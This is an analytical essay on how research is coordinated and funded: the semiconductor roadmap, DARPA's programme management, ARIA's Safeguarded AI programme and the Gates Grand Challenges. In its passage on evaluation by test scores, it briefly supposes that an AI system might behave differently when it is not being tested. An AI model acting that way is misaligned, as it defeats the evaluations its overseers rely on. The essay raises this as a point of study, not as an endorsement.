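The 2005 edition added a category for temporary workarounds. People in the industry called the red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The colours were also a rough guide to who should pay for the work. Kyu explains that companies were expected to fund work on the nearest two generations themselves, while all parts of the industry shared the cost of the next two. Universities, government laboratories and consortia were to lead the search for ideas for later generations.

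In 2001 a memory cell, which stores one bit, took up 0.135 square micrometres. The 2001 edition of the roadmap called for 0.0041 by 2013, and the working group marked this target red, meaning that no way to manufacture it was known. Researchers had a solution by 2007, after radically changing the shape of the transistor, and factories were using it by 2013. The 2013 edition gave that year's size as 0.0047, so the 2001 forecast was only 13% too small. The 2011 edition had forecast 0.0031 for 2013, a third too small. The older forecast must have been partly lucky, but it suggests that a long trend could be a better guide than recent optimism.

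The working groups set out requirements and listed possible solutions, and their stated policy was not to prefer any one solution. They also disclaimed any commitment by the participating companies and warned against using the targets in commercial lawsuits.

### The arithmetic of shrinking

A new generation of chips traditionally meant shrinking every length to 0.7 of its previous value. A transistor's area then falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of what it was, so about twice as many transistors fit in the same space. If a generation takes c years, density after T years has grown by a factor of 2^(T/c).

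In 1965 Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and in 1975 he predicted a slowdown to every two years. People use "Moore's law" for both rates and for others in between. Small differences in the cycle matter a great deal over 12 years:

| Time to double | Growth over 12 years |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year (Moore in 1965) | 4,096 times |
| 18 months (bits per memory chip in the 1994 roadmap) | 256 times |
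| 2 years (Moore in 1975) | 64 times |
| 3 years | 16 times |

A company that planned on a three-year cycle while its rivals kept to two years would be two full generations behind after 12 years.

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, memory makers shrank the features on their chips every three years and quadrupled the number of bits per chip over the same period. Shrinking only doubled the number of bits, so they got the other doubling partly by making bigger chips, which cost more. To limit the growth in chip size, many companies shortened the cycle to between two and two and a half years in the late 1990s.

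### Did the roadmap set the pace?

The 2005 edition of the ITRS acknowledged that some people saw the roadmap as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and called this view valid "to a certain extent" because companies had benchmarked each other against the roadmap. If a chipmaker expects its rivals to have a new generation in 2001, it cannot plan its own for 2003. Its suppliers also expect the new generation in 2001 and work to have machines ready by then, which makes the date achievable.

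The dates were also set partly by convention. When the working groups prepared the 1994 edition, many experts doubted that the industry could keep quadrupling complexity every three years. But according to Spencer and Seidel, nobody could agree on a slower rate, so the organisers kept the old one.

If companies had simply obeyed the roadmap, they would have arrived on time. In fact they were often early. This table sets the 1994 roadmap's dates for the first memory chips beside the dates Kyu gives for new generations of microprocessors:

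| Smallest feature (micrometres) | 1994 roadmap | Microprocessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | January 1998 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | July 2001 |
| 0.10 (0.09 in practice) | 2007 | May 2004 |
| 0.07 (0.065 in practice) | 2010 | January 2006 |

The comparison is loose because makers of memory and processors measured features differently. But the 2005 edition of the roadmap, using its own measure for memory chips, put the 70-nanometre generation in 2006, also four years ahead of the 1994 plan.

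The acceleration apparently began with competition. Intel had given up on memory chips, and in 1989, three years before the first roadmap, it decided to move to a two-year cycle to sell new microprocessors faster. Once one big company does this, others try to beat the published date too. The roadmap did not set the pace, though it may still have helped Intel's rivals and suppliers catch up.

Moore's law had also held for about 25 years before anyone wrote a roadmap. It is more plausible that the roadmap prevented a slowdown once transistors became difficult to shrink, and the best evidence is the history of the gate insulator. A transistor is a switch in which a thin insulating layer separates the control electrode, called the gate, from the channel that carries the current. The layer gets thinner as the transistor shrinks, until electrons leak through it. In 1971 Carver Mead of Caltech calculated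 roughly when this would become a problem. By 1991 Moore was asking what the industry would do about it, and in Gargini's account nobody was willing to act.

Gargini credits the ITRS with finally mobilising people after 1998. Governments put large sums into nanotechnology from 2000, and the Belgian research centre IMEC tested the proposed remedies after Sematech declined to build prototypes. Factories adopted strained silicon in 2003, a new insulator with a metal gate in 2007 and a fin-shaped transistor in 2011. The ideas for strained silicon and the fin-shaped transistor were older than the roadmap's call for them, so the roadmap contributed by showing when the industry would need them. Intel and its competitors would surely have noticed the leakage without a roadmap, but perhaps not early enough for several countries to share the research.

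Independent studies are less conclusive. Robert Schaller's 2004 doctoral thesis described the roadmap as "organized innovation", but Kyu points out that Schaller did not examine the gap between writing a roadmap and carrying out the research, where any effect on the pace would have to arise.

In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared Sematech's members with other American chip companies and estimated that membership led companies to cut their research spending by about $300 million a year in total. They took this as a sign that members were sharing work they would otherwise have duplicated. This is good evidence that cooperation saved money, but Sematech spent its first five years without the industry-wide roadmap, and lower spending does not show that the industry advanced faster.

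*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) calculates that keeping up the steady doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This fits the idea that the target was self-fulfilling, since companies determined to meet a deadline will hire as many people as it takes. It also makes the smooth trend poor evidence that the roadmap made research more productive. Any effort that coordination saved was much smaller than the growth in effort, which companies paid for out of booming sales.

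### The forecasts that failed

Spencer and Seidel admitted that roadmaps are out of date "as soon as they are written". Regular editions were meant to fix this, but they failed to do so for clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs through each second. Kahng (2002) gives the 2001 edition's forecasts, and the later figures come from the 2005 edition and from ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007):

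| Edition | Forecast for 2010 | For 2013 | For 2016 | For 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 11.5 GHz | 19.3 GHz | 28.8 GHz | None |
| 2005 | 15.1 GHz | 23.0 GHz | 39.7 GHz | 73.1 GHz |
| 2007 | 5.9 GHz | 7.3 GHz | 9.2 GHz | 12.4 GHz |

The working groups raised their clock-speed forecast in 2005, although Intel had cancelled a 4 GHz processor the year before. That July, committee member Bob Doering called the new targets "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones in several respects (*Chip Industry Entering New Era*, 2005). Kyu, writing after 2017, describes clock rates as often above 3 GHz. The forecasts are for the fastest circuits on a chip, which can run faster than the advertised speed, but this explains only a small part of the gap between forecast and actual speeds.

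The mistake was about heat. The power a circuit uses is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move to switch), V the voltage and f the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed what happens if the voltage shrinks along with the lengths:

- C and V each fall to 0.7, and f rises by 1/0.7.
- Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.49.
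- The area also falls to 0.49, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before, so fitting twice as many into the same space doubles the heat. By the mid-2000s engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further, because transistors that switch at a very low voltage leak current even when they are off.

The 2005 edition contained enough information to show that chips built to its forecasts would produce much more heat. It forecast that between 2005 and 2013 the half-pitch would fall from 80 to 32 nanometres, clock speed would rise more than fourfold and voltage would fall only from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. If every transistor switched equally often per cycle, those numbers would imply roughly seven times as much heat per square millimetre. The clock forecast grew at 17% a year because one working group expected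 transistors to get faster at that rate. In 2007 the chip design group cut the growth to 8%, citing the recent slowdown and a limit of 200 watts per chip. By then, six years of editions had passed without this change. Dividing the work among specialists made the tables possible, but it also meant that a contradiction between two tables could go uncorrected.

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints with light of a much shorter wavelength, was also late. Ishiuchi (2006), who chaired the Japanese roadmap committee, reported that the 2005 edition listed it as a candidate from the 45-nanometre generation, which its tables placed in 2010. Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, began using it for production only in 2018 and 2019. The delay did far less harm than it might have because the roadmap listed several candidates for each generation. Chipmakers kept using the older 193-nanometre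 light, with water between the lens and the silicon, and exposed the most difficult patterns more than once. Listing several candidates also meant that some work was abandoned, as the 2005 edition dropped three others, including a 157-nanometre light source.

The roadmap also called for a move to silicon wafers 450 millimetres across, which would have cut the cost of each chip. The 2005 edition set the move for 2012, and Allan (2010) reported a new date of 2014 to 2016. Chipmakers eventually shelved the idea and still make advanced chips on 300-millimetre wafers.

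The 2005 edition had described the 2012 date more as a way to focus the working groups on the problems than as a forecast. It also warned readers not to treat red numbers as targets. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the roadmap hard to hold to account. A supplier that had invested in tools for 450-millimetre wafers would have lost the same money whether or not the date was meant as a forecast.

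### What the timetable left out

The 1992 organisers restricted the roadmap to silicon CMOS, the standard way of building transistors for digital chips. Their successors in 1994 argued that CMOS made up over 75% of the market and that advances in it would benefit everything else. Kyu calls the restriction lucky, because CMOS turned out to have many more generations left than people might have feared.

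A shared timetable can make such a choice self-reinforcing. Once hundreds of suppliers are building machines for the next generation of CMOS, a rival technology has to compete with all of them and catch up with a target that moves every two years. The ITRS gave new kinds of device their own chapter only in 2005. Gargini notes that engineers had shown by 1994 that they could join several chips in one package, an approach that leading processors now use heavily. Shrinking may have been the cheaper way to improve a chip in those years, so the delay doesn't prove lock-in. But a plan organised around smaller features gave companies little reason to test whether another approach would have been cheaper.

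Performance also improved in ways that the roadmap's clock-speed row did not measure. When clock speeds stopped rising, designers put several processors on one chip, and later moved heavy calculations to graphics processors. Programmers, few of whom had helped write the roadmap, had to change how they worked.

The roadmap drew attention to unglamorous work that companies had neglected. The 1992 groups found that the industry was spending too little on design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing, and Sematech started programmes in these areas the following year. They also identified subjects, such as contamination and measurement, that several groups needed but no department was responsible for. Later editions gave some of these subjects their own working groups. A single company would have had trouble seeing these gaps because each of its suppliers handled only one part of the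 work.

### How the roadmap lost what it depended on

The roadmap depended on a single measure that every group could use, a method that engineers could keep extending, and companies that gained by sharing their targets. All three conditions weakened over the roadmap's last decade.

By 2005 the half-pitch of memory chips no longer represented the whole industry's progress, because processors and flash memory were shrinking on their own schedules. The ITRS therefore stopped using one generation number to set the pace. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) explained that products for different markets were using different technologies at different times. For example, a phone needs a long battery life and a radio, whereas a server needs speed. Ten years later the committee recast the project as ITRS 2.0 because, as Semiconductor Digest reported, it thought the old method could not capture how the industry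 was changing. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2015 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* (2015) lists seven sections in the final edition, and only one, "More Moore", was about further shrinking.

Chipmakers were also nearing the limit of how far they could shrink transistors. Unlike the 2013 edition, the final edition expected transistor gates to stop getting shorter in 2020, after which chipmakers would have to stack transistors on top of one another. Memory cells were shrinking more slowly than planned. The 2001 edition had called for a cell area of 0.0019 square micrometres by 2016, but the 2017 successor to the ITRS still gave 0.00265 for 2017. The nearest red table entry was now four years away instead of twelve.

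Sharing targets became less useful as companies dropped out. A new factory cost $600–800 million in the 1990s and about $14 billion by 2015. According to Fudzilla, 19 companies made logic chips with the most advanced transistors in 2001, but only Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries still did by 2016. GlobalFoundries dropped out two years later. Each of the survivors was large enough to deal with its suppliers directly and did not want to tell its rivals its plans. Intel, TSMC and Samsung had already worked directly with a supplier in 2012, when they bought shares in ASML, the Dutch maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines, and helped pay for its research.

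The roadmap may have hastened this by helping to maintain a pace that few companies could afford. Kyu notes that its milestones were for the whole industry and included no analysis of markets or of how a company would recover its investment. But competition was also driving the pace, and costs would have risen anyway.

The association released the last edition on 8 July 2016, as Lobner records, and Semiconductor Digest (2016) quotes the reason as "waning industry participation". The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, continues the work as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). It keeps the 15-year horizon and adds whole systems, data centres and quantum computing, as IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2020 Edition* (2020) explains. The IRDS website passed a million page visits in 2022, so many people consult the new roadmap. But its 2023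 steering committee had members from Europe, Japan and the United States and no longer had any from Taiwan or Korea, where two of the three companies at the leading edge, TSMC and Samsung, are based.

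## How DARPA runs and ends research programmes

DARPA's programme managers can order the teams they pay to follow a plan, whereas nobody could order a chip company to follow the semiconductor roadmap. The US government founded the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union surprised it by launching the first satellite. DARPA has about a hundred programme managers, who come from universities, companies and the armed forces and usually leave after three to five years.

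### Eight questions before any money

Someone who wants to start a programme has to answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier wrote when he ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* gives the current version, which comes to this:

1. What is the goal, in words an outsider would understand?
2. How do people do it today, and where does that fall short?
3. Which part of the idea is new, and what makes it likely to work?
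4. Who would benefit if it succeeded, and how much?
5. What could go wrong?
6. How much money does it need?
7. When will it be finished?
8. Which "exams", halfway through and at the end, would show whether it is working?

The eighth question lets a manager end a project that fails an exam agreed in advance, without having to argue that the idea was bad from the start. It would also be the hardest question to answer in many AI safety proposals, because the field has few tests that people trust.

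Once a programme is approved, the manager invites proposals and usually funds several teams. Some compete on the same problem, and others build parts that the rest will need. A contract normally covers a first phase, with later phases as options that DARPA can decline. At each milestone the manager compares the results with the target and can extend a team's work, change it, end it or move its funding to another team. Outside experts give advice, but the manager does not need a committee's approval.

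Most managers have only a few years to show a result, which gives them a reason to hurry. Because their terms are short, a programme often continues after the manager who believed in it has left.

### One programme from pitch to close

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist, designed the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which Bellamy (2016) dates to 2012. She wanted vehicle software that hackers could not take over remotely. She proposed using formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The usual practice at the time was to test software, release it and fix the holes that attackers found.

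People had promised this for decades, so the programme's proposers had to explain why it would work now. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives several reasons, including faster computers and better tools. Many questions about software come down to whether a very long logical formula can be true, which programs called solvers can check. On the same 2011 computer, the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, while the best from 2011 took 40 seconds.

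DARPA tested the research by hiring professional penetration testers, the "Red Team", to attack the vehicles. The testers had six weeks with the vehicles, the documents and the source code. Before the researchers had changed anything, the testers connected to a small quadcopter in flight, crashed its operator's computer and flew it themselves. DARPA's *HACMS* adds that Boeing's engineers were confident nobody could hack their helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, but that the testers soon took control of it too.

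The programme then ran in three 18-month phases, each ending with another attack. An Australian laboratory wrote an operating system, Galois created a programming language that rules out common memory errors, and Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota worked on proofs about the system as a whole. Only Boeing's people could work on the helicopter, so researchers tried out methods on the quadcopter, which was open to everyone, and Boeing applied them to the helicopter.

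After 16 months the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of new high-assurance code. The researchers had proved that its memory was safe from a large class of attacks, that it would discard any message without the right credentials, and that it would eventually act on any proper message that reached it. Only about 80% of its original satellite navigation still worked. The Red Team spent six weeks trying to break in by radio and failed.

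The researchers rewrote only part of the helicopter's software, putting the critical software in one sealed compartment and leaving the camera's ordinary software in another. The Red Team then got a privileged account inside the camera compartment and still could not get out. DARPA repeated the test in flight with two pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

This is strong evidence, because the attackers were not the people who had built the system and knew everything about it. It does not show that the system was unhackable, though, because the testers could not touch the vehicles and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

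Fisher left DARPA in 2014, well before the programme ended, and Raymond Richards ran the later stages. In the last phase, researchers worked with other vehicles and with partners who might use the results. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress afterwards told the defence department to study such methods. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and convoy trucks. Even with a successful exam and a military owner, people still had to work out what adoption would take. For a later joint effort with the Air Force, DARPA describes projects of about 24 months on working military systems to find out how much time, money and expertise is needed.

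### The parts that did not join

DARPA's first big attempt to plan AI, the Strategic Computing Initiative, went worse. The agency announced it in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next ten years. The standard history is *Strategic Computing* (2002) by Alex Roland with Philip Shiman. The plan was a pyramid, in which better chips would make faster computers possible, and faster computers would run programs that could see, understand speech and reason. Those programs would then go into a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

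Each layer depended on the one below it being ready on time. But the application teams had their own demonstration deadlines, so they could not wait for a new kind of computer or a general vision program. They used the equipment they could get and wrote software for their specific tasks. Meanwhile, the researchers in the layers below pursued questions that interested their own fields. By 1987 the driverless vehicle could follow a test road at up to 20 kilometres an hour. This was an achievement, but the vehicle was of little use to an army and used less of the work from the rest of the pyramid than the planners had intended.

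Roland and Shiman put much of the blame on the missing connections. The two men most responsible for the plan, DARPA's director Robert Cooper and the head of its computing office Robert Kahn, had disagreed about whether the applications or the technology should lead, and both left in 1985. Their successors had other priorities. One cut the AI work severely, DARPA ended the vehicle project in the late 1980s, and what remained became a programme for faster computers. Some parts of the plan, especially parallel computing, did well separately.

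The chip industry also had layers of technology that depended on one another, but its roadmap worked better because thousands of engineers already knew roughly what the next generation needed. In 1983, nobody knew what machine vision would require. Setting deadlines could not supply that knowledge, and managers could not make two unfinished technologies work together by cancelling contracts.

### The same data and the same score

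The speech-recognition research inside Strategic Computing went differently. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, had attacked the field for "glamour and deceit", by which he meant impressive demonstrations that taught nobody anything, and American funding had shrunk. The linguist Mark Liberman's 2010 obituary of the speech researcher Fred Jelinek describes how DARPA's Charles Wayne found a way to fund the field again in the mid-1980s. Wayne gave every team the same recordings to learn from. A neutral government laboratory, now called NIST, scored their systems on recordings the teams had not seen, and the teams had to explain their methods to one another when the scores came out.

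The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), calls this the common task framework. It has three parts: public training data, competitors with the same task, and a referee who scores entries on hidden data. For speech the score was the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substituted, dropped and inserted, and N is the number of words the person really said. If someone says ten words and the system gets one wrong and misses another, the rate is 20%.

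The early tests used questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Later ones used newspaper text and then telephone conversations between strangers. In 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of such conversations, which matched the professional transcribers it had tested, though IBM soon measured an error rate of 5.1% for careful transcribers. Liberman generalises that error rates fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through small improvements, until they approach a floor set by the task and the data. Better computers and far more data would have helped anyway, so the method doesn't explain all of this progress. But it let managers see which ideas worked without having to trust anyone's demonstration.

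Judging a research programme by test scores depends on the score measuring what people want. A lower word error rate is almost always better for somebody who needs a transcript. An AI system that gives fewer harmful answers on a published test might be safer, or its developers might have trained it on similar questions. Keeping the test data hidden reduces that problem, but does not help if the system behaves differently when it is not being tested.

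In the vehicle races DARPA went further and specified only the result it wanted. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle first completed a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert within the time limit. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about 7 miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race over 132 miles in October 2005. Five of the 23 starters finished, and all but one got further than any vehicle had in 2004. Stanford's car won in just under seven hours, using software that had learned partly from examples of human driving.

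The 19 months between the races overstate how quickly the technology advanced, because Carnegie Mellon had been building driverless vehicles since the 1980s with money from Strategic Computing, the programme that had supposedly failed. Still, setting a date for the second race surely concentrated people's efforts. The government wanted the races to help the Army, and Congress had set a goal in 2000 that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, but the Army came nowhere near it. Google, however, hired several of the races' veterans and started its own driverless car project in 2009.

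### Where the model fits, and how copies have done

Famous programmes are a poor sample, as famous problem lists are. In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues define the DARPA model by two elements: an agency with flexible administration, and programme directors with real authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. They think it suits research with a practical mission, on early-stage technologies, in a field whose existing institutions are passing over good ideas. It is less suited to mature technologies, which companies can improve, or to research driven purely by curiosity, which gives directors no mission to manage towards.

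*ARPA* (Fuchs, 2019) contrasts DARPA with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which picks outstanding biologists and lets them follow their own ideas. At DARPA the mission comes first, and the staff have the power rather than the researchers. Neither arrangement is better in general, and a young field might benefit from some of each.

The best data come from ARPA-E, the energy department's copy of DARPA, which made its first awards in 2009. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used its internal records in two papers. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* found that programme directors preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic, rather than simply taking those with the highest average scores. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020) found that directors reviewed progress every quarter and often revised milestones,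 budgets and end dates during a project. These studies show that managers used their freedom, but they can't show that the changes produced better technology, because nobody ran the same projects without a manager.

Goldstein and three other colleagues came closer to measuring results in a 2020 paper in *Nature Energy*. They compared 25 young companies that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and similar clean-technology firms. The funded companies patented much more than any comparison group. They did better in business than the rejected applicants, but no better than the other clean-technology firms. ARPA-E apparently could help companies invent things, but it had no customer ready to buy the inventions.

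Other copies of DARPA have had mixed results. Congress set up a homeland-security version in 2002, but according to William Bonvillian, who studies these agencies, its parent department never gave it much independence. The intelligence agencies' version, IARPA, did better with a method like Wayne's. From 2011 it had five teams forecast the same world events and scored them by the same formula. After two years one team, co-led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, was so far ahead that IARPA dropped the other four.

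The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* (2021) reported that Lander, then President Biden's science adviser, described a health agency with limited terms and freedom to start and stop projects. This became ARPA-H, which also uses Heilmeier's questions (ARPA-H, 2024). The government dismissed its first director in 2025, before anyone could judge her programmes. A new agency can easily adopt the questions, but it also needs independence from its parent organisation.

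### What Safeguarded AI set out to prove

The nearest equivalent in AI safety is Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, the British agency that received the list of 23 mathematical challenges when it launched. ARIA committed £59 million to the programme, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad".

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) starts from a weakness in the usual ways of checking AI systems. An evaluator asks a model a set of questions and counts the unsafe answers. If 3,000 randomly chosen questions produce none, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only for questions drawn in the same way. Users will ask other questions and connect the model to other software. Skilled people who try to provoke bad behaviour cannot try everything either.

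He wanted a guarantee that covers a whole family of situations:

for every situation C in the family I, P(harm | the system operates in C) ≤ p.

Here p is a limit that people have agreed to accept. The family can be infinite, so no amount of testing will do, and somebody has to prove the statement. His proposed workflow, the "gatekeeper", would go like this:

1. AI models help human experts write a mathematical model of the part of the world that matters, such as a power grid, together with a precise definition of harm. People review every change.
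2. Another AI model is trained to control the system in a way that is easy to verify.
3. AI models search for a proof that the controller keeps the risk below p. They produce a certificate, which a small and trusted program can check.
4. If the certificate passes, the operators put the controller to work.

Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, so people don't have to trust the AI that finds the proof, but they do have to trust the model of the world and the definition of harm. In one of Dalrymple's example definitions, the chance of the controller harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.

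His larger hope was that rival countries and companies would all accept the restriction. He argued that this might be in their interest if the approach could make advanced AI safe enough within 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. The argument rested on a simplified game-theoretic model and was the most speculative part of the plan.

The first calls for proposals followed the phased pattern. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the theory work had up to £3.5 million for its first year, split among 10 to 16 awards. For the machine-learning work, the largest single item, ARIA (2025) offered £1 million to up to five teams to prepare full proposals, and one team would then win £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget.

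Unlike Strategic Computing's planners, Dalrymple also learned to bring in the application teams early. He had first planned to fund them last, but after feedback he moved them to second so that people who knew about power grids or drug supply could tell the theorists what they needed.

### What ARIA stopped

ARIA stopped the £18 million competition before its closing date of 1 October 2025. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) describes the decision. Dalrymple had told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. Frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the abilities he was about to pay a team to develop. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised he could. The chief executive agreed to it on a call.

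The rest of the plan then changed as well:

| Part of the 2024 plan | Objection it had to answer | What ARIA did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools for writing models, definitions and proofs | Nobody can state exactly what "safe" means in the real world | Kept them, widened their scope and added the £18 million |
| Machine learning | Even if they could, a provably safe system would not be competitive | Cancelled it in late 2025 |
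| Applications such as power grids and clinical trials | Even if it were, nobody would use it | Let the first projects finish, cancelled the second phase and switched to cybersecurity |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains the third change. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general chat service. That made most sense if companies might hold back AI that could do serious damage in the wrong hands, a hypothesis that ARIA now says the pace of progress has falsified. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme, replaced Dalrymple as its director in 2026, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. She gives a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, judging that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely in the time available, so she wants to make society more resilient to AI instead.

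ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes a new £20 million applications call, dated 20 May 2026. The call is for three to six teams to build security software, such as parts of the defences around critical infrastructure, and to prove its key properties with AI's help. A separate team attacks the results, as in HACMS. The two programmes are connected through Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive.

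The call explains why AI might reduce the work that verification takes. Verifying seL4, the small operating-system core that protected the helicopter, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In a test of more than 12,000 programming tasks, off-the-shelf AI models produced verified programs for 82% of those in one formal language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean. However, the tasks are much smaller than an operating system.

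The schedule is much faster than DARPA's was. HACMS had 18 months between tests. Here, teams build for six weeks, attackers get one week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the result and choosing the next target. By December 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, new teams could apply at any time, with reviews every quarter.

### Was the change right?

Dalrymple's forecast about machine learning has held up well so far. In the autumn of 2026, general-purpose systems from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote very long Lean proofs of famous theorems, and a specialised team that had started with £18 million in late 2025 would have struggled to keep up. The money for tools will probably achieve more.

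The case for dropping the power grid work is weaker. Dalrymple's second and third objections were the interesting ones, and they remain unanswered. ARIA knows that companies did not wait for gatekeepers, but not whether a controller with a proof of safety could have run part of a grid as well as existing methods. The programme no longer has a dedicated way to find out before it ends. One project that ARIA highlights interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of their work, and the cancelled phase would have built on groundwork like this.

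Cybersecurity is also an easier place to use proofs. A program's possible behaviour is bounded, and its designers can write down most of what it must never do. ARIA's call excludes attacks that rely on deceiving staff, badly configured systems or compromised suppliers, and estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Cybersecurity is a sensible choice for a programme with 18 months left. But Dalrymple's original application rules already favoured subjects that scientists understood and could predict. The new focus moves the programme further from the hardest case, an AI system that talks to millions of people, for which there is no agreed model of harm.

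Resetting the target every eight weeks suits a subject that keeps changing, but it makes failure harder to see. In HACMS the quadcopter was the same at the start and the end, so the two attacks were comparable. A team that picks a new target each time can always pick one it expects to reach, although ARIA has to approve the choice. Adoption by real users would be better evidence, and is the programme's ultimate test of success according to the call, but it will mostly come after the funding ends.

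### DARPA's own work on AI assurance

Several DARPA programmes have related goals. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception sought defences against inputs designed to fool a machine-learning system. Assured Autonomy looked for ways to keep checking vehicles and other machines that learn. AI Quantified seeks mathematical guarantees about when an AI system will work and when it will fail. SABER pairs techniques for attacking AI with teams who try them on new military systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*. All four concern whether a system does what its military operator wants, which overlaps with AI safety but leaves out the worry that a very capable system might pursue goals of its own.

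### The decision-maker and the customer

ARIA showed that a British agency without military backing can cancel planned work as readily as DARPA does. Three people cancelled the programme's largest planned award in a few conversations, when most grant-giving bodies would have felt obliged to finish a competition so close to its deadline. The decision wasted months of work that teams had put into proposals, but having a research group spend two years on abilities that companies were about to release would have wasted more.

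ARIA didn't follow a stopping rule, though. No team had failed an exam, and Dalrymple didn't realise that stopping was possible until a colleague suggested it. An AI safety funder could improve on this by writing down a stopping rule at the start, such as ending a project if a commercially available general model does the job as well as the specialised one. The decision would then depend less on someone happening to suggest it. DARPA now reviews quantum-computing companies in stages with a similar aim.

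DARPA's customer is much harder to copy. *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by two former DARPA leaders, argues that the agency's programmes end in demonstrations because a convincing demonstration changes minds. In the HACMS case, the people who needed convincing worked for the same department and could pay for the next step. The people who would have to adopt a method for making frontier AI safe mostly work at a few companies, which are racing one another and have no obligation to ARIA. ARIA plans to give its tools away and hopes these companies will train their models on them. They may well do so, since tasks with checkable answers are useful for training, but the resulting models might be better at writing proofs and no easier to control.

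## How grand challenges and blind tests work in global health and biology

At DARPA an official chooses a goal and then looks for teams. In January 2003 Bill Gates announced Grand Challenges in Global Health, which would first ask scientists around the world which goals to choose. His foundation offered $200 million for the program, which was modeled on Hilbert's list. Biologists had by then spent nine years on CASP, a much cheaper exercise in which teams predict the shapes of proteins and then find out whether they were right.

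### From a thousand ideas to 14 challenges

The foundation gave the choice to a board of 20 scientists and public health experts from 13 countries. Its chair, Harold Varmus, was a Nobel laureate who had run the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Varmus, Klausner and colleagues, 2003) explains how the board worked.

The board struggled at first to define a grand challenge, then settled on a call for a specific innovation that would remove a critical barrier to solving an important health problem in poor countries. By this definition, malaria is a big problem but not a grand challenge. Someone proposing a challenge had to name one barrier and describe the path forward once it was removed.

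Between May and July 2003 the board received 1,048 submissions from 75 countries. A small committee merged overlapping ones. The full board then met for two days in August, heard members present each candidate, and decided by consensus. Members asked whether the roadblock was discrete, whether a solution would be usable in poor countries, and whether many scientists were already working on it, which would make the challenge redundant. People who draw up problem lists seldom ask this last question, which is about counterfactual effect.

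The resulting 14 challenges included vaccines that need no refrigeration, a genetic method for wiping out or disabling insects that carry disease, and a single staple crop containing a full range of nutrients. Some were much easier to judge than others. Researchers can easily test whether a vaccine survives a week in the heat, but the sixth challenge was to learn which immune responses protect people, and it is hard to say when that work is finished.

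The definition worked best for diseases that scientists already understood, and Varmus and colleagues acknowledge that this is one reason the list leans heavily towards infections. It ruled out exploratory research, although they note that such research usually underlies breakthroughs. It also ruled out training scientists and building laboratories in poor countries.

Researchers submitted about 1,600 proposals, according to the five-year review in Deccan Herald. In 2005 the Gates Foundation announced 43 grants worth about $437 million, more than twice what Gates had first offered. Most of the money went to established scientists in large teams, who had to meet agreed milestones and plan how poor countries would get whatever they invented.

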